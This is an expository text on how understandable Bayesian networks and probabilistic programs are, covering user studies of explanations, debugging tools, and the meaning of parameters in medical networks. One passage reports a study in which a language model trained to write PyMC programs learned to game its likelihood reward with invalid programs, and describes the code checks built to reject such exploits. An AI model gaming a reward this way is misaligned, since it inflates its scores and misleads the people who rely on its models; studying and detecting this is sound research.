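Sevilla and colleagues asked 25 of their professional contacts, mostly in computer science and engineering, to compare three methods of explaining inferences in the Asia network. The baseline stated how the probability had changed and showed the bar charts before and after. The second method used factor arguments. The third, an incremental method by Kyrimi and colleagues, sorted the important findings into those that supported the change and those that didn't. The researchers discarded the answers of four people who had rushed or misunderstood the task.

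| | Baseline | Factor arguments | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to follow (1 to 5) | 3.63 | 3.83 | 2.93 |
| Helped to understand how and why (1 to 5) | 3.24 | 4.10 | 3.15 |
| Votes for the most helpful method | 9 | 27 | 5 |

Participants clearly preferred the factor arguments, but the baseline gave no reasons, so it could hardly have scored better on helping people understand how and why. Participants didn't know which method the researchers had invented, which makes it less likely that they preferred it out of politeness. Some found the factor arguments too detailed.

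In an earlier study, people liked the plain network best. Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?*, asked 20 people to imagine they were detectives investigating a man's death. Police had found his body with stab wounds, and a woman had admitted having a knife. Participants saw the same network in five forms: the plain network, an argument tree based on support graphs, a set of scenarios, a table with three levels of detail, and the most probable explanation in words.

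Eleven of the 20 said the plain network gave them the most insight, compared with four for the scenarios and three for the written explanation. The table received 11 votes as the most confusing form, and 13 people couldn't draw any conclusion from it. Using the scenarios, 12 people reached a conclusion without doubts. The network came from a paper on the scenario method, which may have given the scenarios an advantage. The arguments in the tree also used terms such as "infinite" that participants found confusing.

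The incremental method did badly in one study, and a table from an earlier version of it did badly in the other. The studies' results seem to conflict on whether explanations are better than a plain network, perhaps because they tested different explanations and the detectives had no factor arguments to choose from. Neither study can show whether people understood the network better in one form than in another. In the detective study, for instance, someone could reach a confident conclusion about the murder that was quite different from the network's, and this would still count as a success for the method.

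Butz and colleagues state that they measured perceived understanding, not actual understanding. A larger account of this research appeared as *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience* (2022), whose abstract also describes the outcome as perceived understanding. Nyberg and colleagues credit the 2022 study with measuring performance as well, but according to Butz's thesis, which presents the same research, the study recorded whether users said they understood, not whether they did. The main result was again that people found the networks easier to interpret than the explanations of them, although scenarios and short sentences helped.

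People may also prefer an explanation for reasons that have little to do with the model. In *Evaluating the Usefulness of Counterfactual Explanations from Bayesian Networks* (Butz, Hommersom and colleagues, 2024), participants chose between statements about what could have prevented a bad outcome. For example, they could read that they wouldn't have heartburn if they had less stomach acid, which is a direct cause, or if they had eaten a banana, which is something a person can do. The 49 participants preferred the more actionable statement in 63 percent of their 637 answers. The length of the causal chain made no overall difference, although some explanation methods are based on the assumption that shorter chains are better. Participants never saw the networks, so the study didn't test whether the statements helped them understand a network.

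### Ratings from the general public

Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2025), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, tested factor arguments on people who mostly had little experience with Bayesian networks, although many worked in computing, engineering or finance. Like the separate study by Nyberg and colleagues, this one recruited 124 people through Prolific. Participants read an introduction to Bayesian networks, watched a video and took a short quiz.

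The participants had just read an introduction, and most understood the basic ideas. About 84 percent could say which of two variables caused the other in a diagram, and 85 percent knew that a finding can change probabilities against the direction of an arrow. But only 65 percent correctly identified an example of a node, although all the participants had some education beyond school. Of the 121 people whose quiz answers the paper reports, 22 confused a node with a probability and 16 confused it with an arrow. These mistakes matter for decomposability, which depends on people knowing what the parts are.

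The researchers kept 88 people for the main analysis. They removed three for poor or AI-written answers, eight for finishing in under 15 minutes, and 25 for scoring less than four out of five on the quiz. The ratings therefore come from people who had understood the introduction fairly well.

Each person saw one case from a network about car insurance. In one case, a car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the driver's medical treatment cost about $10,000. These facts raised the probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8 to 55.3 percent. Participants first rated the prediction in their case without an explanation. Most found it clear and reasonably well justified, but most also wanted an explanation. They then saw two factor arguments, and large majorities agreed that the reasoning was clear, that the explanation helped them understand and that it increased their trust.

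The paper concludes that explanations "significantly improved" understanding and trust, but the design can't establish this. Participants rated different statements before and after the explanation, so the study can't measure a change in any one rating. It also had no group without explanations, and the paper reports no statistical test of the difference. Most importantly, the study didn't ask participants to predict anything, such as whether severe damage would be more or less likely if the car had had airbags. The researchers acknowledge that their questions were mainly about perception, and that people might respond differently if they had to rely on a prediction in a serious situation.

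The written comments are more informative than the ratings. Several participants noticed that the text and the picture didn't seem to match. According to the conclusion of one argument, the findings "weakly" raised the likelihood of severe damage, but the bars showed a rise of more than 40 points. Both were accurate, because the text described a single path and the bars showed the effect of all the findings together. Other participants asked how much each fact had counted, why the program had grouped certain facts together, and where the initial probabilities came from. Many wanted to change the facts and see what happened, which ordinary software for Bayesian networks already lets users do.

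### Whether ratings track performance

Participants in the experiment by Nyberg and colleagues also filled in a standard usability questionnaire after answering the questions, which allows a rough check of ratings against performance. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating was 50 in the group without explanations and between 57 and 60 in the other groups. People who had answered more questions correctly tended to give higher ratings (a correlation of 0.41), even though nobody had told them their scores.

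A correlation of 0.41 means that ratings account for only about 17 percent of the variation in performance. The groups with explanations gave higher ratings and did much better on questions about findings, but they showed no detectable advantage on the path questions that needed a further inference. The ratings alone couldn't have shown which of these skills had improved. The questionnaire asked about the system's usability, not about understanding, so asking people directly what they understood might produce answers that correlate more or less strongly with performance.

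### Transparency or post-hoc explanation

Most of the methods in these studies produce what Lipton calls post-hoc explanations. Each explanation starts with a particular set of findings and a posterior the software has already calculated, so a new patient needs a new explanation. Butz and colleagues call recent methods for Bayesian networks "typically post-hoc, local, and model-specific", where "local" means that each explanation covers a single prediction.

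Like post-hoc explanations of neural networks, factor arguments only approximate the calculation. Sevilla and colleagues describe their formula for the effect of each step as purely heuristic, and a reader who relied on it could be wrong about a posterior by 10 points or more. The program shows only the strongest few arguments, so a reader can't tell whether many weak opposing arguments would together have made a difference.

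A reasonable counterargument is that users can check these explanations against the model. The explanations consist of the model's own variables and arrows, and someone who doubts a step can look up the table behind it. Nyberg and colleagues report each finding's contribution as an exact difference between two of the network's posteriors, so anyone with the software can check it by removing the finding. Users of a neural network often have no comparable way to check whether an explanation describes what happened inside the model. For naive Bayes, the explanation and the model are nearly the same, because a list of the prior and every finding's contribution to the log-odds is the full calculation, which a reader can add up.

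Derks and de Waal distinguish between explaining a model, which means describing its nodes, arrows and tables, and explaining its reasoning, which means showing how particular findings led to a particular posterior. Explaining the model supports decomposability for every later use of the network, but the programs in these studies mostly explain reasoning. They rely on the network being decomposable, since an argument about "tuberculosis or cancer" wouldn't help if nobody knew what that node meant, but they don't make the whole network simulatable.

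An explanation could still improve simulatability if people could apply what they learned from it to other cases. Someone who has seen several explanations of common effects might expect that a surge will usually explain away a fault, and might even learn to check the table for exceptions. To test this, researchers could explain a number of cases, take the explanations away, and ask people to predict the network's posteriors for findings they hadn't seen. None of the studies described here did this. The closest test was the question about ice cream and the two others like it, which participants answered no better with explanations than without.

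## What readable code shows about a probabilistic program

The user studies in the previous section used networks with a fixed set of nodes that all fitted on a screen. A probabilistic program can describe such a network, but it can also describe thousands of variables in two lines, or a model whose number of variables changes from run to run. The length of the code is therefore a poor guide to the size of the model.

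### Loops and recursion

Suppose 10,000 students take an exam, and a program describes their abilities like this:

```
for each student i from 1 to 10,000:
    ability[i] = random_normal(0, 1)
```

Here `random_normal(m, s)` draws a number from a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) reproduces a similar model in PyMC, a probabilistic programming library for Python. One line declares the abilities of all the students, and another declares the difficulties of all the questions. The example has six students and six questions, but someone could change both numbers to 50 without adding a line.

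Loops make the parts of a model easier to understand. A reader who understands the line for one student understands it for all of them, and can tell that the program treats them all alike, which would be difficult to see in a drawing with 10,000 nodes. But loops also hide how hard inference will be. If every student answers every question, the network's treewidth is the number of students or the number of questions, whichever is smaller. An edit that raises the smaller number from 6 to 50 therefore raises the treewidth from 6 to 50.

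A reader can at least unroll a loop of fixed length into an ordinary network. Recursion, in which a function calls itself, may leave no fixed network to draw:

```
function tree():
    if random_true(p):
        return 1 + tree() + tree()
    return 1
```

Each call makes two more calls with probability p and otherwise stops, and the function returns the total number of calls. If the average total E is finite, then E = 1 + 2pE, so E = 1 / (1 − 2p). With p = 0.4 the average is 5 calls, and with p = 0.49 it is 50. With p = 0.5 the function is certain to finish, but the average is infinite. With p = 0.6, a third of all runs never finish. Most programmers could explain every line of this function, but few would guess from reading it how much a change of 0.01 in p can affect the number of calls.

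*Usability of Probabilistic Programming Languages* (Blackwell, Kohn and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes languages by whether they guarantee that every program has a finite set of random variables. Stan, BUGS and Infer.NET guarantee this by permitting random choices only in certain places, while universal languages such as Church, Anglican and Pyro permit them anywhere. Someone who reads a Stan program and knows the size of the dataset can in principle draw the whole network, but a reader of a program in a universal language may first have to work out whether it finishes.

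### Eight schools, line by line

Nussbaumer, Böck and Cito (2025), in *Online and Interactive Bayesian Inference Debugging*, use a well-known model of whether short-term coaching raises scores on the SAT, an American admissions test. Each of eight schools supplied an estimate of the effect and a standard error for that estimate. In pseudocode, the model is:

```
average = random_normal(0, 10)
spread = random_half_cauchy(5)
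for each school i from 1 to 8:
    effect[i] = random_normal(average, spread)
    observe(random_normal(effect[i], error[i]) is result[i])
```

Statisticians call this model *hierarchical* because the first two variables set the distribution from which the program draws the next eight.

The first line encodes the modeller's belief, before seeing any data, that the average effect is probably within 20 points of zero and is as likely to be harmful as helpful. The second line uses a half-Cauchy distribution with scale 5 for how much schools differ. Half of its probability is below 5, and it has a long tail of much larger values. The fourth line draws every school's effect from the same bell curve, so the model does not account for how many hours of coaching each school gave. The last line treats each result as an unbiased measurement with a known standard error.

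A reader can dispute each of these assumptions separately. Someone who is sure that coaching can't lower scores would change the first line, and someone who knows the hours of coaching would add them to the fourth. This property is called decomposability, and short programs like this one have a good deal of it.

Reading the code can also reveal mistakes. The PyMC version printed by Nussbaumer and colleagues leaves the school number off the data variable in its last line. If that variable holds all eight results, the program compares each school's effect with every school's result, counting each result eight times. It would probably still run without an error message.

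Taka, Stein and Williamson (2023), in *Does Interactive Conditioning Help Users Better Understand the Structure of Probabilistic Models?*, separate three things people may want to know about two variables: whether they are related, in which direction one affects the other, and by what formula. They argue that people can see the relation and the formula in code at a glance, but that seeing the direction depends on how well they can interpret the mathematics. In the eight schools model, for example, the code clearly shows that `spread` affects `effect[i]`, but a reader has to know what the second argument of a bell curve does to see that a larger `spread` makes extreme effects more likely without changing their average.

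### What a program assumes about the data

A modeller may find every line of a program reasonable and still reject what the lines imply together. Modellers test for this with a *prior predictive check*, in which they remove the observed data, run the program many times and look at the simulated data it produces. This requires no inference, because the program only has to run forwards.

In the eight schools model, about 6 percent of these imaginary experiments include a school where coaching changes scores by more than 100 points. In about 1 percent, some school has an effect of more than 600 points, which is impossible because each section of the SAT is scored from 200 to 800. Both percentages come from the long tail of `spread`, and neither is visible in the code. The long tail does little harm here because the eight real results make such large values very improbable.

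The exam model can go wrong more seriously. Suppose the log-odds of a correct answer are the student's ability minus the question's difficulty, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The model then gives almost every student a probability between 0.01 and 0.99 of answering a given question correctly. If a cautious modeller raised both standard deviations to 10 in order to assume less, about three quarters of the probabilities would be below 0.01 or above 0.99. The wider prior on ability and difficulty would therefore make a much more extreme assumption about exam results, that nearly every student is almost certain to know, or not to know, the answer to most questions.

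### Unknowns that trade off

The posterior can also contain relationships that don't appear in the code. Suppose there is only one school, `spread` is fixed at 10, and the school reports an effect of 10 points with a standard error of 1. The school's effect is the sum of the average effect and the school's own deviation from it. The program draws these two independently, but the reported result gives information only about their sum, so they are negatively correlated in the posterior.

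| | Before the result | After the result |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 0 ± 10 | 5.0 ± 7.1 |
| The school's deviation | 0 ± 10 | 5.0 ± 7.1 |
| Their sum | 0 ± 14.1 | 10.0 ± 1.0 |

The numbers after ± are standard deviations. The sum is now known to within about a point, but each part is still very uncertain. The two parts have a correlation of −0.99, so if one is higher than expected, the other must be lower by nearly the same amount. This is explaining away with continuous quantities. Someone who looked only at the separate summaries of the two parts would conclude that the data was almost useless.

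With eight schools the trade-off is weaker, because the other schools also provide evidence about the average. But the ten unknowns form 45 pairs, and a reader would have trouble telling from the five lines of code which pairs end up closely linked. People usually find out by plotting the posterior draws.

### Code that leaves out the calculation

Probabilistic programs can be short because they leave inference to other software. *Stress-Testing Assumptions* (2026), a guide to Bayesian causal inference, explains that a Stan file specifies only the priors and the likelihood (the probability of the data given the unknowns). *Probabilistic Programming with Sufficient Statistics for faster Bayesian Computation* (2025) compares the code for a simple Stan model to what someone would write on a whiteboard.

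Some packages hide the model as well. According to the same paper, brms, a package for the statistical language R, generates Stan code for the user, whereas rstanarm runs ready-made Stan models in the background. An rstanarm user won't see the code that defines a model unless they look for it.

Hiding the calculation works well until inference fails. Nussbaumer and colleagues report that the eight schools program, as written above, would not give a good approximation to the posterior with the sampler settings they show. To fix this, they change the settings and also replace the line for `effect[i]` with two lines:

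```
    z[i] = random_normal(0, 1)
    effect[i] = average + spread * z[i]
```

This is the remedy for funnel-shaped posteriors described earlier. Both versions give `effect[i]` the same distribution, and a reader thinking about schools would see no problem in the original line.

The new version is also slightly harder to read. `z[i]` is the school's distance from the average in units of the spread, which is meaningful, but few people would choose it to describe coaching. The modeller gives up a little decomposability to get a more reliable answer.

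Blackwell and colleagues say that experts may have to read a program with the inference algorithm in mind to work out why inference failed. The program then no longer works purely as a description of the world. *A Visual and Interactive IDE for Probabilistic Programming* (2014) notes that it is hard to tell whether a wrong prediction comes from the model, a bug in how the data are represented or a poor choice of algorithm. A reader of the model's code can directly check only the first of these.

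### A program whose posterior no algorithm can compute

In these examples the posterior exists and software can approximate it, even if it takes some effort. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010), in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, proved that this isn't always so. They constructed two random quantities that a computer can easily generate together, but for which no algorithm can compute the distribution of one given the other. In outline, the program does the following:

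1. Pick a whole number N at random, with each number a fifth as likely as the one before. Use N to choose a computer program from a numbered list of all possible programs.
2. Generate a number X between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time, running program N for one more step before each digit.
3. Toss a fair coin for each digit, with one exception. If program N halts at this step, use a biased coin that gives 0 two thirds of the time.

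Anyone could follow these instructions. To get 100 digits of X, we run the chosen program for about 100 steps and toss 100 coins.

Suppose we observe X exactly and want the posterior for N. If program n never halts, all the digits of X come from fair coins, so X has a density of 1 everywhere. If it halts, one digit is biased, and the density is 4/3 or 2/3, depending on the value of that digit. Bayes' rule multiplies each density by the prior probability of n and divides by the total over all n. Apart from a constant factor, this total is a base-five number with one digit per program. The digit is 3 if the program never halts, and 2 or 4 if it does.

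An algorithm that could compute the posterior to any accuracy would therefore reveal, digit by digit, which programs halt. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program. Ackerman and colleagues give a second version in which the posterior changes smoothly with X, so the difficulty doesn't come from sharp jumps in the distribution.

Another of their theorems concerns software meant to derive true facts about a distribution's posteriors from its code. For any such software, and any distribution and observed value, the same distribution can be coded in a way that leaves the software unable to extract any informative fact. Rewriting the eight schools program can make sampling fail in practice, and this theorem shows that rewriting a program can make such software fail even with unlimited time.

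The result is narrow, however, because it applies only when X is observed to infinitely many digits. Ackerman and colleagues show that conditioning on discrete observations is computable under mild assumptions, so rounding X to 20 digits makes the posterior computable. Conditioning is also computable when the observation has a bounded, computable density given the unknowns, or when independent noise with such a density is added to the measurement. The eight schools model meets this last condition because every result has a bell-shaped measurement error. Most models that statisticians write also meet it, so the theorem is not a reason to distrust them.

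In the difficult cases, we can add a tiny amount of noise and compute the posterior for the blurred measurement. This posterior approaches the exact one as the noise shrinks, but no general algorithm can determine how little noise is enough for a given accuracy. "Computable" only means that an algorithm would finish eventually, so every finite network of discrete variables has computable posteriors, even when exact inference would take far too long.

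### How well people understand and debug these programs

In 2019, Blackwell and colleagues wrote that basic questions about the psychology of probabilistic programming had received very little attention, and they knew of only a few experiments. In one, published in 2016 by Gorinova and others, people with little experience of probabilistic modelling used an editor that showed the code alongside a network diagram and a chart of each variable's distribution, all updated as the code changed. Participants debugged and described programs faster and more confidently than with an ordinary editor. They were also more likely to describe how the variables depended on one another instead of going through the code line by line.

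Taka and colleagues tested whether people could work out a model's structure from plots of its simulated output. They split 26 participants, who did not need to know any statistics, into two groups of 13. Both groups saw a grid of plots showing how each pair of variables varied together before any data were observed. One group could also select a range of values for one variable and watch the other distributions change, which the researchers call *interactive conditioning*. Participants answered 19 multiple-choice questions about three models.

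For the simplest model, a bell curve whose mean and standard deviation were each set by another variable, the interaction made no clear difference, since both groups mostly did well. It helped most with a less familiar model:

```
a = random_normal(0, 10)
b = random_half_normal(10)
c = random_half_normal(20)
random_number = random_uniform(a - c, a + c)
```

The group with static plots had an estimated chance of a correct answer below one half on five of the six questions about the model with a half-normal distribution (a bell curve restricted to positive values). People who could interact with the plots did clearly better on three of the six, including whether `b` affects `random_number`, and also did better on a question about the structure of a hierarchical model. Only about half of each group correctly answered the hardest question, which asked for the formula connecting four variables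 in the hierarchical model.

The participants never saw the code. Anyone who had read the four lines above would have known that `b` is irrelevant, because the last line doesn't use it. The odd shape of the plot led people without the interactive tool to suspect a relationship. Code seems better for showing which variables a line uses, and plots for showing what happens when one of them increases.

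Participants with the interactive plots were generally more confident, and on at least one question their confidence rose although their accuracy didn't. They also had somewhat less statistical training than the other group, which makes their better results more convincing. But the groups were small, and the study covered only prior distributions. It is probably harder to find trade-offs in a posterior, where the relationships may not match any line of code.

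Blackwell, Raymond and colleagues, in *Domain-specific probabilistic programming with Multiverse Explorer*, studied a visual language for programming simulated cars. A timeline shows each driver's decisions as a branching diagram, and an animation above it shows the results of 1,000 runs at once. Where a car's position varies between runs, the car appears as several transparent "ghosts", which are more solid in more likely positions. Eighteen participants from a university, with an average age of 22, answered 83 percent of the test items correctly. All of them could explain why a particular car crashed, and 94 percent could say how to prevent it, although some needed a hint to find a run in which the car crashed.

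One part of this study is directly relevant to reading a program without running it. Half of the participants had to explain a scenario from the timeline alone, and the other half from the animation alone. Everyone in one group succeeded, but only 44 percent did in the other. According to the paper's text, the animation group got the perfect score, but according to its tables, the timeline group did. Several participants complained that the timeline was hard to follow on its own, which fits the text, but people can find a task hard and still do it correctly. The study also didn't compare the tool with another one, so the overall score of 83 percent shows only that people could learn to use it.

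Experienced users have trouble too. Nussbaumer and colleagues gave three faulty PyMC programs to 18 people who already knew the subject: eight students who had taken a course on it, seven researchers and three practitioners. Each person had up to 30 minutes per program. For the first, they could use search engines, documentation, standard plots and a chatbot. For the other two, they could also use the researchers' debugging tool, which displays the sampler's progress and warns of likely problems. The order of the programs was random, so six people worked on each one without the tool and 12 with it.

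| Program | Unknowns | Faults fixed without the tool | Faults fixed with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 3 | 67% | 92% |
| Signal detection | 20 | 6% | 69% |
| Eight schools | 10 | 6% | 75% |

The averages and standard deviations behind the two figures of 6 percent imply that in each case one person fixed a third of the faults and the other five fixed none. One fault in the signal detection program was a set of unused random variables, which came from a copying mistake the researchers themselves had made while preparing the task. Someone could find this fault just by reading the code, but at most one of the six people without the tool fixed it. Perhaps the others were looking for problems with the sampler, or didn't think that unused variables mattered.

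The tool's effect is probably somewhat smaller than it appears in the table. Everyone worked without the tool first, so they had more practice by the time they used it. The researchers tried to adjust for this with a statistical model and still estimated that the tool raised the chance of fixing a given fault in the eight schools program from 20 to 69 percent. But they also chose the faults, and the tool had a specific warning for the main fault in that program.

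A user can also fix a program without understanding why it failed. The warning about the eight schools model points to the line that causes the problem and supplies replacement code. One participant was willing to try the change because the tool recommended it, and another complained about not being told what the change would do.

### Programs written by language models

Language models now write some probabilistic programs. In *AutoStan* (2026), a coding agent edits a Stan file, runs the sampler and keeps the change if the model better predicts data that wasn't used to fit it. On five datasets, its changes ranged from writing a suitable hierarchical model immediately to adding an explicit description of contaminated data. In *Model Discovery Agent*, a language model proposes each candidate theory as a program in NumPyro, a Python library.

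A person can read the resulting code as they would a colleague's. However, the agent in *AutoStan* chooses between versions by how well they predict, and this score doesn't reward code whose parts make sense to a specialist. Neither system's developers report testing whether people understood the programs.

In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write PyMC programs and rewarded it when a program gave the data a high probability. Within the first few training steps, the model began writing programs that scored higher without describing the data any better. These programs ran, but they weren't proper probability models. A simple example of this kind of fault is a program that observes the same data point twice.

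A reader would notice the repeated `observe` line in a four-line program but could more easily miss it in a longer one. An extra term added to the score can also look like a legitimate part of the model. The researchers therefore wrote automatic code checks, including a restricted version of Stan, and these rejected every type of exploit they had discovered. A program that passes can still describe the data badly, so a person has to judge its assumptions.

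Karwowski and colleagues believe that human scientists would never write such programs. Few would do so on purpose, but a scientist could produce the same effect by accidentally leaving the school number off a line of the eight schools model. A rule against using a data point more than once would catch that mistake too.

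## Whether the parts of large networks keep their meaning

The exam program could describe 10,000 students in one line because it treated them all alike. Large medical networks rarely have this kind of repetition, so each disease and symptom needs its own node and table. People who build networks with experts try to give every node a sensible name, which the nodes in the network Muehlhauser imagined in his footnote lacked. Several of these builders published their networks and explained how they built them, so we can check how well this works.

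### Nodes and numbers

bnlearn's *Bayesian Network Repository* gives the sizes of networks that researchers often use to test software. The last column below divides the numbers in the tables by the number of nodes.

| Network | Nodes | Arrows | Numbers in the tables | Numbers per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIA | 8 | 8 | 18 | 2 |
| ALARM | 37 | 46 | 509 | 14 |
| MILDEW | 35 | 46 | 540,150 | 15,433 |
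| PATHFINDER | 109 | 195 | 72,079 | 661 |
| ANDES | 223 | 338 | 1,157 | 5 |
| DIABETES | 413 | 602 | 429,409 | 1,040 |
| LINK | 724 | 1,125 | 14,211 | 20 |
| MUNIN | 1,041 | 1,397 | 80,592 | 77 |

The number of nodes in a network is a poor guide to how much there is to read. ALARM and MILDEW have the same number of arrows and almost the same number of nodes, but MILDEW has over 1,000 times as many parameters. LINK has nearly seven times as many nodes as PATHFINDER but a fifth as many parameters.

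The difference comes from how many values each variable can take and how many parents each node has. A node with k values needs k − 1 numbers for every combination of its parents' values. A true-or-false node with three true-or-false parents therefore needs eight numbers. If all four variables had ten values, the node would need 9 × 1,000 = 9,000 numbers, but the graph would look the same.

At ten seconds per number, someone could read all of ALARM's tables in an hour and a half. PATHFINDER's would take 200 hours and DIABETES's nearly 1,200. Size alone doesn't make the networks less decomposable, since Lipton asked for parameters that a person *can* understand, whether or not anyone has read them all. But a mistake like the mislabelled row in the student network's grade table is much easier to miss among thousands of rows.

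Many published networks have much smaller tables. Leonelli's collection contains 214 networks, most of them from papers published since 2020. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) uses 80 of them and reports that nodes with more than three values are rare, although 11 of the 80 networks have nodes with five. If a node and its two parents have three values each, the table has nine rows and 18 numbers, which an expert could read in three minutes. The collection's summary table, which *bnRep_summary* (2025) documents, gives the largest number of parents and values in each network, so a reader can work out how big a network's tables could be before opening it.

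### What the parts of PATHFINDER stood for

In *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, Heckerman (1991) describes how he built PATHFINDER with Bharat Nathwani, an expert in lymph node diseases. The network helps less specialized pathologists diagnose these diseases from tissue samples. One node stands for the disease and has 63 possible values, on the assumption that a sample shows exactly one disease. The other nodes stand for features, most of them visible under a microscope. One feature is the share of the sample taken up by follicles (round clusters of immune cells), and its values are ranges such as 11–50 percent and over 90 percent.

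An arrow from the disease to a feature means that the feature's probabilities differ between diseases. An arrow between two features means that one gives information about the other even when we know the disease. For example, in some diseases, abundant follicles make it much more likely that the channels between them are partly or completely destroyed. Each number is the probability of one value of a feature, given the disease and any other parents.

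The network needed 74,854 numbers, slightly more than bnlearn lists for its copy. Nathwani supplied 13,736 of them in 39 hours, averaging about ten seconds each. The rest followed from what Heckerman calls *partitions*. For each feature, Nathwani first grouped the diseases he thought had the same probabilities, then gave one set of numbers per group. For one type of altered follicle, the 63 diseases fell into five groups.

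The groups often had a medical meaning. For necrosis, the presence of dead cells, Nathwani grouped diseases by how aggressive they are, because an aggressive disease kills cells faster than the immune system can remove them. In an earlier version without partitions, he had estimated what was really the same probability many times and given slightly different answers. He could rarely reproduce an estimate to more than one significant figure. Those tables made necrosis appear to help distinguish diseases that Nathwani considered alike in this respect.

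The full tables therefore convey less than the judgements behind them. A conditional probability table can contain dozens of identical rows, but it has no place to record the reason, which is that the diseases are equally aggressive.

### One number per cause

CPCS, a network about diseases of the liver and bile ducts, began as a program that simulated patients for medical students. In *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks*, Pradhan, Provan and colleagues (2013) converted the program's knowledge base into a Bayesian network with 448 nodes and 908 arrows. The nodes stand for predisposing factors, diseases, findings, and intermediate states of the body that link diseases to findings. Diseases and intermediate states can be absent, mild, moderate or severe.

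With full tables, a network like this would be unreadable. The table for a four-valued node with five four-valued parents has 4⁵ = 1,024 rows and needs 3,072 numbers. Nobody could give a separate medical opinion on each combination of five diseases at four levels of severity.

Pradhan and colleagues used the *noisy-MAX*, which extends the noisy-OR to variables with more than two values. Each cause independently produces the effect at some level, possibly not at all, and the effect takes the highest of these levels. An expert therefore only has to judge what each cause does by itself, which takes at most 60 numbers in this example.

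Suppose two diseases can each enlarge the liver. The first two rows below show the effect of each disease alone, and the third row follows from them.

| | No enlargement | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First disease only | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Second disease only | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Both diseases | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

The liver is normal only if neither disease enlarges it, which has a probability of 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35. The enlargement is at most mild if neither disease causes a severe one, which has a probability of 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. The probability of a mild enlargement is therefore 0.72 − 0.35 = 0.37, and that of a severe one is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28.

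Koller reports in the lecture slides *Independence of Causal Influence* that this approach reduced the number of parameters in CPCS from 133,931,430 to 8,254. This makes the network far more decomposable, but inference can still be very slow, as Quickscore showed for the noisy-OR.

The saving depends on an assumption about medicine. Under a noisy-MAX, two diseases that each cause at most a mild enlargement can never cause a severe one together. If they can in reality, no choice of the 60 numbers will represent that. But the assumption seems reasonable fairly often. Li, Poupart and van Beek (2011) describe a study of three real networks whose builders had specified full tables. Noisy-OR or noisy-MAX relations fitted up to half of those tables well. Many large tables may therefore contain a much simpler judgement that a reader can't see, though many others don't.

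The numbers in CPCS are also less precise than they look. The researchers translated most of them from the original program's scores, which rated how often findings accompany diseases on a scale from 0 to 5, and assessed over 560 more themselves. Because the scale had only six grades, a reader can't use the scores to justify a translated probability over a slightly higher one.

There is some doubt about what these numbers mean, too. Pradhan and colleagues define the number on an arrow as the probability of the effect when that cause is present and all the others are absent. *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision In Probabilities?* (2013), which uses a version of the same network, describes it as the probability of the finding given the disease. The two can differ, so an expert would need to know which to give. For example, if a disease causes a finding with probability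 0.8 and other causes produce it in 30 percent of patients, then 86 percent of patients with the disease will have the finding (1 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86).

### The leak

No medical network includes every cause of a symptom. Builders of noisy-OR and noisy-MAX networks therefore add a *leak*, an imaginary cause that is always present and stands for the causes they left out. *Abstraction in Belief Networks* (2013) explains that the leak probability is the probability that a finding is present when all its causes in the model are absent.

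This definition is clear, but it depends on which causes are in the model. Suppose the leak for an enlarged liver is 0.02. One of the modelled causes is a disease that 10 percent of patients have and that enlarges the liver with probability 0.8. If we remove the disease from the network, the leak has to cover it as well:

new leak = 1 − (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.10 × 0.8) = 0.098

The leak is now almost five times as large, although nothing about the liver has changed. It also now depends on how common the disease is. In a hospital where 30 percent of patients have the disease, the leak would be 0.255.

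Adding a cause creates the opposite problem. If someone puts the disease back but forgets to lower the leak, the model counts the disease twice, and the probability of an enlarged liver among patients with no other modelled cause rises from 0.098 to 0.171. Nothing in the graph would reveal that the leak is wrong, because the new node is well named, its arrow is medically correct, and the number on the arrow is right.

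Pradhan and colleagues dealt with this by writing software that recalculates the leaks whenever a user extracts part of CPCS. They report a proof that, in networks arranged in layers with no arrows within a layer, this preserves the probability of each finding. But it doesn't preserve how often findings occur together. Suppose the removed disease also causes jaundice, with the same probabilities and the same original leak. In the full network, the probability that a patient with no other modelled cause has both findings is 0.065. In the reduced network the two leaks are independent, so that probability is 0.098 × 0.098, or about 0.01. The researchers acknowledge that extracting part of a network loses information, and they planned to measure how much.

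### Nodes added for convenience

Some nodes are there because they make the model easier to build. PATHFINDER has several, and they vary in how much they obscure.

One node records whether medium-sized and large cells together make up more than half of a sample. Heckerman and Nathwani needed it because the nodes for each cell size used ranges such as 11–50 percent, which are too coarse to show whether the total exceeds half. A pathologist would still recognize it immediately, because the definition of one of the diseases includes this threshold.

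They also merged some features. The number, size and position of the nucleoli (small bodies inside a cell's nucleus) had three values each, which makes 27 possible combinations. The merged node needed only five values, because many combinations make no difference or can't occur. For example, a cell without nucleoli has no nucleolus size. The merged node is probably easier to understand than the three it replaced.

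A node called TOTAL 100% is harder to interpret. Six features give the percentages of different cell types, which must add up to 100. To represent this properly, the builders would have had to connect all six features to one another. Instead, they treated the six as independent once the disease is known, and made them parents of an extra node with a single value, which the software always enters as a finding. The node's table assigns a probability of 1 to combinations of ranges that can add up to 100 percent and 0 to all others. One rule generates all of the table's more than 2,000 rows, so nobody needs to read them.

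This node changes what the numbers in other tables mean. Suppose that in some disease, each of two cell types has a probability of 0.4 of making up more than half the sample. The tables treat them as independent, so they assign a probability of 0.16 to the impossible case where both do. Once the extra node rules this out, the probability for the first cell type becomes (0.4 × 0.6) / 0.84 = 0.286. A pathologist would find 0.4 in the table, but the network would behave as if it were 0.286. Unless the software corrects for it, the rule also counts as evidence against any disease whose tables give impossible combinations a substantial probability.

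Heckerman presents the TOTAL 100% node as an approximation. Anyone who later copies the network may not realize what the node does. The bnlearn repository, for instance, removes "dummy nodes with a single level" from its networks. Removing TOTAL 100% from a copy of PATHFINDER in this way could let the six percentages add up to well over 100.

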